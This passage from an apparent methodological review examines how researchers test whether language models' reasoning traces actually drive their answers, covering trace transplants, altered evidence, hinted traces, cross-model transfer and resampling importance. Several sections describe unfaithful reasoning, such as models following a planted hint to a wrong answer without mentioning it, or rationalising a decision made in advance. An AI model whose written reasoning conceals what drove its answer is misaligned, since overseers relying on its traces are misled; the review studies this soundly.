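3. A model wrote a trace for each version. The Vulcan trace described a Greek god of the sea and a Roman god of fire and found them different. The Neptune trace described two gods of the sea and found them alike.
4. The tested model answered each question with the other question's trace.

The scores are the indirect and direct effects defined earlier, with accuracy as Y. If the model switches from "no" to "yes" on the Vulcan question when given the Neptune trace, its accuracy on that question drops from 1 to 0. The direct effect is also scored against the original answer, "no". If the model is given the Neptune question with the Vulcan trace and follows the question, it answers "yes", which must count as wrong for the direct effect to be large.

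The table gives the results, with effects in percentage points.

| Task | Questions | Model | Accuracy | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 500 | ChatGPT | 69.2% | 15.3 | 9.1 |
| StrategyQA | 500 | GPT-4 | 93.5% | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K | 300 | ChatGPT | 70.1% | 56.3 | 1.01 |
| GSM8K | 300 | GPT-4 | 81.1% | 21.01 | 30.01 |
| Cause and effect | 175 | ChatGPT | 58.8% | 21.1 | 27.4 |
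| Cause and effect | 175 | GPT-4 | 72.5% | 29.1 | 48 |

Paul and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was better than ChatGPT at reasoning over the steps on StrategyQA and the causal questions, while ChatGPT had the better indirect effect in mathematics. Both models are long out of date, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

The paper is inconsistent about which model wrote the traces. It defines the natural indirect effect using traces from the tested model, but its implementation details list GPT-4 as the source of all of them. The two descriptions agree when GPT-4 is the tested model. For ChatGPT, the paper also reports separate results using traces written by GPT-4, with indirect effects of 2.6 on StrategyQA, 57.8 on GSM8K and 4.6 on the causal questions. The ChatGPT figures in the table therefore most likely come from ChatGPT's own traces.

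It's also unclear whether every substitute was written for an altered question. The prompt for the counterfactual traces asks for different intermediate steps to answer the same question, and the paper's examples fit that description. One question is whether members of the Green Party of England and Wales can vote in the USA. The substitute trace is about this same question but includes the false claims that the party was registered in the USA and that people living in England can vote there.

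In another example, the question is whether an albatross could fly from Bucharest to New York without a rest. According to the substitute reasoning, it could not if the distance were more than 15,000 km. Llama-3-70B answered that it could, and Paul and colleagues marked this as a failure to follow the substitute reasoning. But the real distance is about 7,670 km, so the model's answer is consistent with that conditional statement.

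### Comparing models with different accuracy

A more accurate model can have a larger indirect effect without relying more on its trace. Suppose a model always adopts the conclusion of the trace it is given, and its traces reach the right conclusion for a share *a* of both the original and the altered questions. If the questions are yes-or-no and the alteration flips the right answer, a trace that gets the altered question wrong supports the right answer to the original. The model is then correct on *a* of the original questions with its own traces and on 1 − *a* with the swapped traces. Its indirect effect is the difference, 2*a* − 1, which rises with accuracy even though the model relies completely on the trace at every value of *a*.

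With the StrategyQA accuracies in the table, this maximum is 38.4 points for ChatGPT and 87.0 for GPT-4. The measured effects of 15.3 and 40.0 points are 40% and 46% of these maximums, so most of the gap between the two effects may come from GPT-4's higher accuracy. The correction is rough, because on the causal questions, which also have two possible answers, ChatGPT's effect of 21.1 points exceeds its supposed maximum of 17.6.

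On GSM8K, a wrong trace for the altered problem would rarely end in the original answer, so the maximum effect is close to the model's ordinary accuracy. ChatGPT's effect was 80% of that maximum and GPT-4's was 26%, so the models do differ here.

The same limit may affect a finding about longer problems. ChatGPT's indirect effect was 65.6 on GSM8K problems with two reasoning steps and 25 on those with seven, and Paul and colleagues concluded that longer reasoning is less faithful. But models usually get fewer long problems right, and accuracy that is already low has less room to fall, so the smaller effect may partly reflect lower starting accuracy.

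### A trace about the wrong question

When GPT-4 received altered steps for a GSM8K problem, it often judged them incorrect and wrote correct ones instead, which Paul and colleagues report as the reason for its low indirect effect. The altered steps contained numbers from a different problem, so rejecting them was reasonable. GPT-4's score of 21.01 shows how often it followed a trace that visibly didn't belong to the question, and we can't infer from this how much it relied on its own traces.

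The Neptune trace has the same problem. It never mentions Vulcan, so a model asked about Vulcan could follow the question, follow the trace, or use both. The trace correctly identifies Poseidon as the god of the sea, and a model that combines this with its own knowledge of Vulcan will answer "no". The test would then record no effect, although the model used part of the trace.

Choosing an alteration that leaves the answer the same doesn't help. If the altered question asked about Mars, the god of war, the trace would presumably also end in "no". A model that copied this conclusion would answer correctly, and the indirect effect would be zero.

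Paul and colleagues avoided this on two tasks by asking GPT-4 for questions with a different answer. Replacing the numbers in a GSM8K problem also nearly always changes the answer, though it won't if the calculation doesn't use the replaced numbers. Even when the correct answer is different, the trace may not reach it. When Paul and colleagues checked GPT-4's traces by hand, they judged 94% correct on StrategyQA, 82% on GSM8K and only 65% on the causal questions.

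Larger alterations to the question are more likely to change the answer, but they also make the mismatch easier to detect. If a researcher changes one number in a word problem, most of the trace still fits the original question, but changing every number makes nearly every line conflict with it. A low indirect effect after a large alteration may therefore mean only that the model detected the swap.

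### Altering the evidence instead of the question

A researcher can keep the question the same and alter a document that the model reads with it. Li, Shi and Li (2026) did this in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, using questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue that require combining facts from several paragraphs. For each question, they replaced the answer throughout the supporting paragraphs with another of the same type, such as a different birthplace for the comedian Jimmy Fallon. They kept the original and altered documents only if another model could recover the intended answer from each, which left 683 pairs from HotpotQA and 417 from MuSiQue.

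The tested model wrote one trace from the original evidence and one from the edited evidence. Li and colleagues kept only pairs in which each trace stated its own answer and not the other, then tested all four combinations of evidence and trace. They counted how often the model's answer matched the evidence, the trace, or neither. These counts are more informative than accuracy, which would fall whether the model adopted the trace's answer or the conflict merely confused it.

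They also presented the trace in two ways. In a continuation, they put the trace in the model's own thinking block after the evidence, and the model immediately gave a short answer. In a separate call, they put the trace and then the evidence in a new user message. The table shows how often the answer followed the evidence when the trace and the evidence disagreed.

| Model | HotpotQA, continuation | HotpotQA, separate call | MuSiQue, continuation | MuSiQue, separate call |
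|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0% | 78.0% | 11.8% | 62.1% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.6% | 74.2% | 9.5% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1% | 60.1% | 10.7% | 40.7% |

The same model, given the same trace and evidence, can thus appear to depend mostly on either one. For Gemma and Qwen, much of the difference came from the order of the text. When the separate call listed the evidence first and the trace last, their rates of following the evidence on HotpotQA fell by 36.4 and 31.3 points.

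Deleting the trace would not have revealed this. When the trace and the evidence agreed, including the trace raised accuracy by similar amounts in both setups, within 4.7 points of each other. Researchers studying how a model treats its own reasoning should put the trace in the continuation, because it normally appears there.

Whether the model could reason further also mattered. When Qwen3-14B continued from the trace on HotpotQA, it followed the trace in 72.2% of conflicts and the evidence in 14.1%. Adding an instruction to check the trace against the evidence barely changed these results. When Qwen instead reasoned from the start, with the old trace supplied as notes that might be wrong, it followed the evidence in 86.6% of conflicts and the trace in 4.4%. A low indirect effect can therefore arise because the model had a chance to reason again.

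Most of the trace's influence may also come from its conclusion. In separate tests of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, accuracy with only the last line of the trace was within 2 points of accuracy with the full trace. If a transplanted trace ends by stating its answer, the test may measure little more than whether the model copies it.

### Adding a hint and taking it away

Macar and colleagues altered questions in a way that may not be visible in the reasoning trace. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions from MMLU with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They then moved the resulting reasoning to the same question without the hint.

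The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. The researchers chose 40 problems on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points. For each problem, they selected by hand one trace that gave the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint. They truncated this trace after each sentence in turn, placed each truncated version under the question without the hint, and had the model continue it 100 times.

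A July 2025 account of the experiment, *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, illustrates the calculation with a 30-sentence trace. With no transplanted text, the model might give the hinted answer 10% of the time. If this rises to 30% when the first eight sentences are transplanted, those sentences have added 20 percentage points.

In the experiment, the share of answers matching the hint usually rose gradually as the transplanted part got longer, with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The model didn't immediately reverse course, even though it no longer had the hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". They argue that a model makes many small choices as it reasons, such as which fact to recall or whether to question its last step, and that the hint slightly biases each one. Across all their traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen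 a hint.

These traces fit their new context much better than the Neptune trace does. The question and answer options are identical, and the trace never mentions the missing hint. The model might have written each sentence without the hint. The July 2025 account suggests, without systematic testing, that a hint might raise the probability of a typical word from 10% to 15%.

In informal tests, other models failed to find the flaws in hinted traces, and even frontier models that could easily answer the questions often agreed with the faulty reasoning. A simple classifier based on word counts could tell hinted traces from unhinted ones with 65% to 75% accuracy. Hinted traces contained fewer words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "maybe".

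The fit is still imperfect because small differences compound. If each of ten sentences were 1.5 times as likely with the hint as without it, the whole passage would be about 58 times as likely. The transplanted text also contains fewer doubts than usual. As in von Recum and colleagues' paraphrasing experiment, this could make the model less likely to check what came before, regardless of the text's arguments.

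### Why the selected traces exaggerate the average

The natural indirect effect averages over all the traces a model writes for the altered question. Macar and colleagues averaged only over traces that led to the hinted answer, which can give a much larger number.

Suppose a model answers B 10% of the time without a hint and 30% of the time with one, and it always gives the answer its trace reaches. If a researcher transplants randomly chosen traces written with the hint, 30% of the answers will be B, so the effect is 20 percentage points. If the researcher transplants only those that ended in B, all the answers will be B, and the effect will appear to be 90 points.

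This selection also produces a rising curve without any hint. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model answers B after the first i sentences of a trace. Averaged over all the traces that the model writes without a hint, pᵢ stays equal to the starting probability, p₀, because continuing the model's own traces is the same as sampling it from the beginning. But for traces that eventually led to B, the average is:

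E[pᵢ | answer B] = E[pᵢ²] / p₀

Among traces that end in B, the average chance of ending in B, measured at any point in the trace, can never be lower than p₀, the chance at the start. Suppose p₀ is 10% and, halfway through, one fifth of traces have a 50% chance of ending in B and the rest have no chance. The average over all traces is still 10%, but every trace that ends in B comes from the first group. The curve for those traces therefore rises from 10% at the start to 50% halfway and 100% at the end, even though the model never saw a hint.

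A proper control would be traces that happened to end in B when the model answered the same questions without the hint. If the text of the hinted traces fully explains their answers, transplanting them should push the model towards B about as strongly as transplanting the control traces. If the hinted traces push it less, the hint probably also influenced the original answer in ways that the text does not capture.

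The other selection criteria limit how widely the result applies. The researchers kept only problems on which the hint changed the answer, which happens less than 20% of the time. They also kept only traces that didn't mention the hint. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) found in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* that the two models with visible traces mentioned the misleading information in 81% to 98% of them, so traces without such a mention may be unusual.

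The finding still holds that the words of these 40 traces could lead the same model towards the hinted answer without the hint. But these problems mean that the height of the curve doesn't estimate how much of a typical hint's influence passes through the trace, and that the curve's gradual rise isn't necessarily due to the hint.

### Different hints, different curves

Linzmayer and Elhadad repeated the transplant on 40 medical traces from the same model. Half came from questions that included a fabricated clinical claim supporting a wrong answer, and half from questions that merely asserted the wrong answer was correct. All 40 traces gave the wrong answer without mentioning the added information. They cut each trace every four sentences and sampled 30 answers at each cut.

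In the median trace, the chance of the wrong answer reached 50% about a third of the way through (0.35) with a fabricated claim, but only at 0.72 with a bare assertion. Linzmayer and Elhadad suggest that false evidence shapes the reasoning early, while an asserted answer has its influence closer to the conclusion.

This explanation is plausible because a false clinical finding gives a model something to reason about from the start. But Linzmayer and Elhadad acknowledge that they had no matched traces from questions without misleading information. The late rise after a bare assertion may simply reflect when the model normally commits to an answer. The difference between the two kinds of hint is stronger evidence than either curve alone, though the two sets of traces may have come from questions of different difficulty.

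### Nudged reasoning or a decision made in advance

A gradual rise can't rule out the rival explanation, post-hoc rationalisation, in which the model settles on the hinted answer first and then writes arguments for it. A model that had already chosen B might present its arguments one at a time, and each would make B more likely when the model continues without the hint.

Macar and colleagues accept that their results are partly consistent with post-hoc reasoning, but consider the hinted traces genuine but biased reasoning. They point out that hints usually fail, which would be surprising if a hint fixed the answer in advance. This is reasonable evidence about hints in general, but weaker evidence about the 40 selected problems, because the researchers chose problems where the hint had worked.

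*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports evidence of early decisions. As in Esakkiraja and colleagues' experiments with tool calls, probes could identify the model's decision before the reasoning began, and shifting the activations could change it. When the shift led the model to a wrong answer, the written reasoning sometimes relied on false premises and sometimes reached a conclusion that didn't follow.

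The two explanations are compatible, since a model can lean towards an answer before it starts reasoning and still need the trace to settle on it. To see how much the trace adds, a researcher could cut the same hinted traces at the same points but leave the hint in place, then ask for an immediate answer. If the model nearly always answered B after the first sentence, it had probably decided already. If the share of B answers grew as more of the trace was included, the written reasoning was helping to produce the answer. The researcher would also need to ask for immediate answers without the hint, so that the two curves differed only in the hint.

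### Choosing the alteration

The best alteration changes the answer but nothing that the trace has to mention. This rules out most arithmetic questions, because a trace for 17 × 34 must contain 34. A planted error is usually a better test for those questions, since it can leave the original numbers in place.

Job applications are more suitable for this method. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates whose résumés were identical except for names suggesting a different gender and ethnicity. They used a regression, rather than transplanting the reasoning traces, to estimate how much of the name's effect the kinds of sentences in the trace could explain. The average was 77.5%, and the mediated effect was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

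A transplant would test this directly, but the traces often name the candidate, in sentences such as "The candidate is John Smith." A researcher would first have to replace names and pronouns with neutral words in both the résumés and the traces, and check that the neutral wording doesn't change the decisions.

Several other choices make the result easier to interpret:

- **Check the traces as well as the questions.** Each trace should support the answer intended for its question. If the researcher discards traces that don't, the report should give the number discarded and the effect before and after, because the filtered result no longer describes the model's full range of traces.
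- **Try alterations of several sizes.** If the effect shrinks as the alteration grows, the model is probably noticing the mismatch. The smallest alteration that reliably changes the answer is then the best choice.
- **Swap in both directions.** Li and colleagues found that models followed the trace more often when it contained the original answer, perhaps because they already knew that answer. A test in one direction would mix this prior knowledge with reliance on the trace.
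- **Look at the effect before the trace states its answer.** A late rise may come only from copying the conclusion.

A second altered question with the same answer as the original can serve as a control. If the original is 17 × 24, the altered question could be 12 × 34, which also equals 408. Its reasoning, "12 × 30 = 360, 12 × 4 = 48, total 408", is visibly for a different problem but ends in the right answer.

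The invented model described earlier rejects the trace for 17 × 34 in 80% of runs, then answers without written working and is right 60% of the time. If it rejected the trace for 12 × 34 equally often, it would answer 408 in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68% of runs, compared with 96% after its own traces and 48% after the trace for 17 × 34. The mismatch would therefore account for 28 points of the 48-point total effect, and copying the wrong total would account for the other 20.

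## Using reasoning written by another model

A researcher can keep the question the same and take the trace from a different model, so that the trace still fits the question. The model that writes the trace is the donor, and the model that answers from it is the recipient. The recipient might never have solved the problem the way the donor did.

Researchers use another model's reasoning for three main reasons. Small models often write poor traces, so Paul and colleagues used GPT-4's instead. Using one fixed trace also lets researchers compare many recipient models on identical text. Finally, transfer between models is of interest in itself, because developers build systems in which one model acts on another's reasoning or a weaker model checks a stronger one.

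The usual measure is how much the donor's trace helps:

Gain = E[Y_B(x, r_A)] − E[Y_B(x, ∅)]

Y_B is the recipient's score on question x, r_A is the donor's trace, and ∅ is an empty trace. The gain is a controlled effect because the researcher chooses the text. The formula doesn't include the recipient's own trace, so the gain can't measure how much the recipient relies on that trace.

A model can make use of good reasoning even if it rarely writes any itself. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, tested five models on 100 medical calculations. A Nemotron model with 1.5 billion parameters got 10% right with an empty trace, 13% after its own trace, and 39% after a trace from GPT-OSS-20B.

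Successful transfer is also weak evidence of how the donor reached its answer. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a judge model used traces to predict models' answers. Traces from a Llama model improved the judge's predictions of that model's answers by 24.0 points, and of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about the task, and a smaller part came from information specific to the model that wrote the trace.

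### Copying the answer or continuing the argument

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, examined what recipients take from a trace. They paired three open donors with four weaker recipients on AIME problems, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and ZebraLogic (puzzles in which the solver fills in a grid from clues). They divided each trace into ten parts and gave the recipient the first part, then the first two, and so on. The recipient had to answer immediately in one condition and could continue reasoning in the other.

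Recipients nearly matched their donors when given the complete trace. The average gap was 0.17 percentage points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic. One recipient, SmolLM3-3B, had solved 10.2% of the ZebraLogic puzzles by itself, while the donors had solved between 79.6% and 96.0%.

A complete reasoning trace usually states its answer, so the model that receives it may only have to copy that answer. Cheng and colleagues call this answer leakage. They compared the point where the correct answer first appeared in each trace with the point where the recipient first answered correctly. On AIME, when the recipient had to answer immediately, 94.5% of its first correct answers came at or after the leak. When it could continue reasoning, 88.1% came before it.

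The researchers detected leaks on AIME by searching the trace for the correct number, which can also appear by coincidence in an intermediate step. Such coincidences would make the 94.5% too high and the 88.1% too low, so they can't explain why recipients that could keep reasoning did so well before the leak.

But the 88.1% doesn't show that the recipients succeeded because of the donor's steps. The recipients could solve between 16% and 46% of the AIME problems alone, and each extra part of the trace gave them another chance to succeed. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked separately at 494 cases in which the recipient failed without the trace but succeeded before the answer appeared. In 47.6% of them, the partial trace mainly offered an approach, such as a useful equation or a way to split the problem into cases, and in 47.4% it mainly offered intermediate results. A language model sorted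 the cases, and its labels matched the researchers' judgement in 42 of 50 cases.

A trace can also leak an answer in pieces. When recipients had to answer ZebraLogic puzzles immediately, they first succeeded when an average of 82.8% of the solution's components had appeared in the trace, compared with 37.7% when they could continue reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of first correct answers came before the trace leaked the answer, even when recipients had to answer immediately, probably because they already knew many of the answers.

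*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) found much less benefit on harder problems. Li and Goyal chose maths problems that the recipients solved in at most one of eight attempts, then started the recipients' reasoning with 20% to 80% of a trace from a stronger model. On the problems that were too hard for all ten recipients, no recipient had a success rate above 9.2%. On problems chosen separately for each recipient, the average success rate was 26.7%, but 18.6% of the partial traces already contained the correct answer.

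With the same kind of help, success rates stayed above 98% on problems that the recipients always solved by themselves. Li and Goyal conclude that the recipients were limited by their ability rather than by the unfamiliar text. This is plausible, but a model can ignore a trace when the problem is easy, so the test doesn't prove that the recipients could follow the donor's reasoning.

### When the recipient matters more than the donor

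As part of their experiment with nine models, Von Recum and colleagues ran a small test in which one model began the trace and another finished it. They cut the traces 30% of the way through, edited them, and then switched models. The table shows the share of problems that the second model solved in at least five of eight attempts.

| Model that finished the trace | Begun by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Begun by R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Begun by QwQ-32B |
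|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3% | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.8% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1% | 98.4% | 99.3% |

Switching the donor changed the result by at most 3.2 points, while switching the recipient changed it by about 30. QwQ-32B did well whichever model began the trace, and the smallest model did poorly even when QwQ-32B had begun it. A researcher who compares recipients on a fixed trace may therefore be measuring mostly how well each one solves problems. QwQ-32B's 97.1% result doesn't show whether it used the weak model's opening or started again.

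The experiment favoured the recipient, since 70% of the reasoning was still to be written and every model had already solved the problems. The donor matters much more when the trace is complete and the recipient can't reason further. The next table gives accuracy on Pal and colleagues' medical calculations, where each recipient answered straight after the trace. For the rows marked "answer removed", OpenAI's o4-mini had deleted every sentence that stated the answer from the trace.

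| Trace | Nemotron-1.5B | OpenThinker-7B | GPT-OSS-20B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 10% | 18% | 45% | 36% |
| From GPT-OSS-20B, complete | 39% | 40% | 43% | 42% |
| From GPT-OSS-20B, answer removed | 26% | 44% | 43% | 40% |
| From Nemotron-1.5B, complete | 13% | 13% | 21% | 22% |
| From Nemotron-1.5B, answer removed | 14% | 15% | 24% | 30% |

When given a complete trace from GPT-OSS-20B, all four recipients scored within four points of one another. Nemotron's trace lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score from 45% to 21%, so a weak donor's trace can still hurt a strong recipient's performance.

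Reasoning transplanted from another model can seem to control the answer if the researcher records only the top choice, but to have little influence if the researcher records how the receiving model ranks the options. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, exchanged traces between models on questions where human annotators disagree. The text of the trace accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy, but the receiving model's own tendencies accounted for more than 80% of the variation in its rankings.

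Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, measured help and harm separately, using four donor models and seven recipient models. Help was the share of a recipient's wrong answers that became right after it read a donor's correct trace. Harm was the share of its right answers that became wrong after it read a trace into which the donor had deliberately put an error. On GSM8K, help ranged from 49% to 99% across recipients but only from 67% to 73% across donors. Harm ranged from 27% to 63% across recipients and from 15% to 77% across donors. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that help depends mostly on the recipient and harm mostly on the donor.

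The conclusion about harm is less certain. The 15% figure is for DeepSeek-R1, which often returned a correct trace instead of adding an error as asked. The result therefore partly reflects how often the donors complied, not just how misleading their reasoning was.

The measured benefit of another model's reasoning also depends on an unusually low baseline. Llama-3.1-70B answered only 304 of 833 grade-school problems correctly by itself, presumably without writing out any working. If it had written out its own reasoning, it might have corrected many of the errors that the other model's reasoning fixed.

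### Hinted reasoning in smaller models

*Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, a small replication of Macar and colleagues' hint experiment, shows how the recipient model's existing preferences affect transfer. It took traces in which DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B had followed a hint to a wrong answer without mentioning the hint, and placed them under the question, with the hint removed, in two much smaller models. The control used traces in which the 14B model had reached the correct answer without a hint.

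| Recipient | Trace from the 14B model | Donor's answer, without the trace | Donor's answer, with the full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 14B model itself | Hinted | 30.3% | 99.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B | Hinted | 28.7% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B | Correct | 33.4% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Hinted | 30.6% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Correct | 36.4% | 84.1% |

Qwen3-1.7B seems to have resisted traces that contradicted the answer it already favoured, whether those traces were hinted or correct. On seven of the 35 problems with both kinds of trace, it followed the correct trace and mostly resisted the hinted one. Without any trace, it had chosen the correct answer to those seven problems 49% of the time and the hinted answer 1% of the time. On six other problems, it followed the hinted trace and mostly resisted the correct one, and it had favoured the hinted answer without any trace. Without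 the control, the results might have suggested that the model could detect bias in some of the hinted reasoning.

The replication used only 36 problems, 28 of which also appear in the published results for the 14B model. Hints had swayed the 14B model on all of them. The 1.5B model learned from the same source as the 14B model, DeepSeek-R1, so the two may share weaknesses, which would make the 1.5B model look especially easy to lead. The two sets of results used different prompt formats, and the software that extracted the answers missed about 6% of Qwen3's. The last column comes from complete traces, so its high percentages may largely reflect copying.

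### Making donors comparable

Reasoning traces from two donor models can differ in correctness, length, style and how early they reveal the answer. Any of these differences can make one donor's reasoning look easier to use.

The simplest way to match correctness is to keep only the problems that every donor solved. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) did this in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, with about 84,000 traces from 12 donors. They gave two small recipients progressively longer parts of each trace and averaged the recipients' accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate donor, but its traces ranked 11th for how much they helped the recipients. OpenReasoning-32B ranked eighth for accuracy and second for helpfulness. Across donors, the correlation between accuracy and helpfulness was −0.39, but the pattern is loose, since Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1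 ranked near the top on both.

Matching correctness in this way leaves mostly easier problems, which a recipient is more likely to solve without help. Wrong traces are also useful, because a recipient that repeats a donor's particular mistake has probably taken it from the trace. Pal and colleagues therefore measured how often recipients agreed with one another as well as how often they were right. Giving recipients the same trace raised agreement from 25% to as much as 66%, and some of the shared answers were wrong.

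Length is harder to match. Gemma-3-12B's traces averaged 686 tokens and OpenReasoning-32B's averaged 5,716, so a tenth of an OpenReasoning trace is nearly as long as a whole Gemma trace. Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length statistically, and the correlation barely changed, to −0.37. A token limit can also distort the comparison. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did better on physics tasks when it continued from a weaker model's work than when it continued from its own. The gain came mainly from cases where DeepSeek's own reasoning had stopped at the 8,192-token limit.

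To hold style fixed, Aggarwal and colleagues had each donor put the error into its own trace while keeping the length and tone. Traces altered this way still need to be checked for coherence. Two people and a language model reviewed 1,000 of them and agreed on 925, judging 227 of those incoherent. The incoherent traces may have misled recipients by confusing them.

Another check is to compare the effect of another model's text with that of the recipient's own. Li and Goyal interrupted 15 models with the opening of a trace for a different question, written either by the same model or by another. For 14 of the models, who wrote the opening made little difference in this test, changing the share of problems they still solved by less than five points.

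Removing the answer affects some recipients more than others. Pal and colleagues found that Nemotron-1.5B lost 13 points with GPT-OSS-20B's trace, but the three larger recipients lost at most two. The smallest model had evidently copied many of its answers. Deleting the final statement of the answer may not be enough, because the remaining steps can leave the recipient almost nothing to work out. Roytburg and colleagues instead used only the parts of each trace before the correct answer first appeared. The donors' ranking stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.84 with the original.

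The trace should also appear in the same position for every donor, and that position should suit the purpose of the test. Aggarwal and colleagues gave the recipient the trace as part of the prompt, and *Reasoning Relay* (2025) put it in the user's message. In experiments with altered evidence, Li, Shi and Li found that models follow a trace in the user's message much less often than one in their own thinking block. Putting the trace in the prompt is a realistic way to pass reasoning from one model to another, but it shows less about how a model treats reasoning in its own turn.

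To draw conclusions about the recipient's own reasoning, researchers also need to test the recipient with its own trace, using the same cuts, deletions and position as for the donor's. If the recipient does equally well with both, the donor's trace may be a reasonable substitute for that task. If it does worse with the donor's trace, researchers still have to find out whether the content or the unfamiliar style is the cause.

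## Resampling the reasoning from the model itself

A model may do worse with another model's trace merely because it would never have written that text. Researchers can avoid this by having the model write the substitute itself. They delete a chosen step and everything after it from the model's own trace, then sample many continuations from what remains. They then sample the same number with the step left in and compare the final answers.

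Suppose a trace for 17 × 24 begins "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68". To test whether the second step affects the answer, a researcher could sample 100 continuations after the first step and 100 after both steps. If 408 is equally common in the two sets, writing the second step made no difference to the model's chance of reaching 408.

### Why sampled text can show cause and effect

A manager who says "I've decided to hire her" nearly always hires her, but he decided before he said so. Getting another manager to say the same words would not have the same result.

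A language model has no memory apart from the text, and each continuation uses new random numbers. Two runs with identical text so far therefore have the same chance of reaching each answer, whether the model sampled the last sentence or a researcher typed it in. Runs with the original step and runs with a substitute start from the same prefix. If the model's activations already encode an answer at the end of that prefix, they do so in both sets of runs, so any remaining difference in the answers comes from the step.

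This argument fails if the prefixes differ. In the interview decisions that Macar and colleagues studied, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" was accompanied by a refusal 99% of the time, but it hardly changed the chance of a refusal because the earlier text had already determined the decision.

### Resampling importance

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied the method to every sentence of 20 traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They chose ten competition problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. They sampled 100 continuations from each point and scored sentence Sᵢ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers:

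Resampling importance = D[p(A′ᵢ) ‖ p(Aᵢ)], where D[P ‖ Q] = Σₐ P(a) log(P(a) / Q(a))

A′ᵢ is the answer when the model rewrites sentence i, and Aᵢ is the answer when the sentence stays. The table gives the divergence for three invented cases, using natural logarithms.

| Effect of the step | Answers without it | Answers with it | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the share of 408 | 408: 60%, 418: 40% | 408: 90%, 418: 10% | 0.31 |
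| Lowers the share of 408 | 408: 40%, 418: 60% | 408: 10%, 418: 90% | 0.31 |
| Swaps one wrong answer for another | 408: 60%, 418: 35%, 398: 5% | 408: 60%, 418: 5%, 398: 35% | 0.58 |

The calculation for the top row is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1) = −0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31. A helpful step and a harmful one get the same score, and a step that leaves the chance of a correct answer unchanged gets the highest score.

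Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, object to the measure on both grounds. They prefer the advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

Advantage = P(a | prefix, step) − P(a | prefix)

Here a is either the correct answer or the answer the model originally gave. If a is 408, the advantages for the three cases in the table are 0.3, −0.3 and 0. The advantage suits questions with one answer of interest. For a decision with several possible outcomes, such as the six kinds of response to the blackmail scenario, the researcher would need a separate advantage for each outcome.

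### Counterfactual importance

When the model rewrites a step, it often writes the same thing again. If 95 of the 100 continuations after "17 × 20 = 340" go on to "17 × 4 = 68", the two sets of runs are nearly identical, and the score will be close to zero even if the model could not do without the step. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only the runs in which the new sentence, Tᵢ, differed in meaning from the old one:

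Counterfactual importance = D[p(A′ᵢ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(Aᵢ)]

To compare meanings, they used a small embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that similar sentences get similar lists. Two sentences counted as different if their similarity was below 0.8.

Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had the highest counterfactual importance on average, ahead of those that recalled facts or carried out calculations. A second model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 into Llama-8B, showed the same pattern. But when Bogdan and colleagues stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer, much as in early answering, calculations affected the answer most.

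One of their problems shows why the two methods disagree. It asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by counting four binary digits for each base-16 digit, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three. In sentence 13 the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of eventually answering correctly rose sharply. Demanding an immediate answer missed this change, because a plan to convert the number doesn't contain the result and can help only if the model has room to carry it out.

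Resampling can also show how one sentence affects another. Bogdan and colleagues compared how often a later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appeared with and without an earlier sentence. In a problem about counting digits in page numbers, the remark "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" made the model 32 percentage points more likely to go through its steps again. Adding up the totals for one digit lowered the chance of a later recheck by 22 points.

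### What the filter for meaning lets through

The threshold of 0.8 was the median similarity between the original sentences and their replacements, so about half of the replacements counted as different. This would have been true even if every replacement had been a close paraphrase. A threshold set this way also depends on which traces the researcher collected. In addition, an embedding model may rate "17 × 4 = 68" and "17 × 4 = 78" as nearly identical, even though the changed digit makes the second equation wrong.

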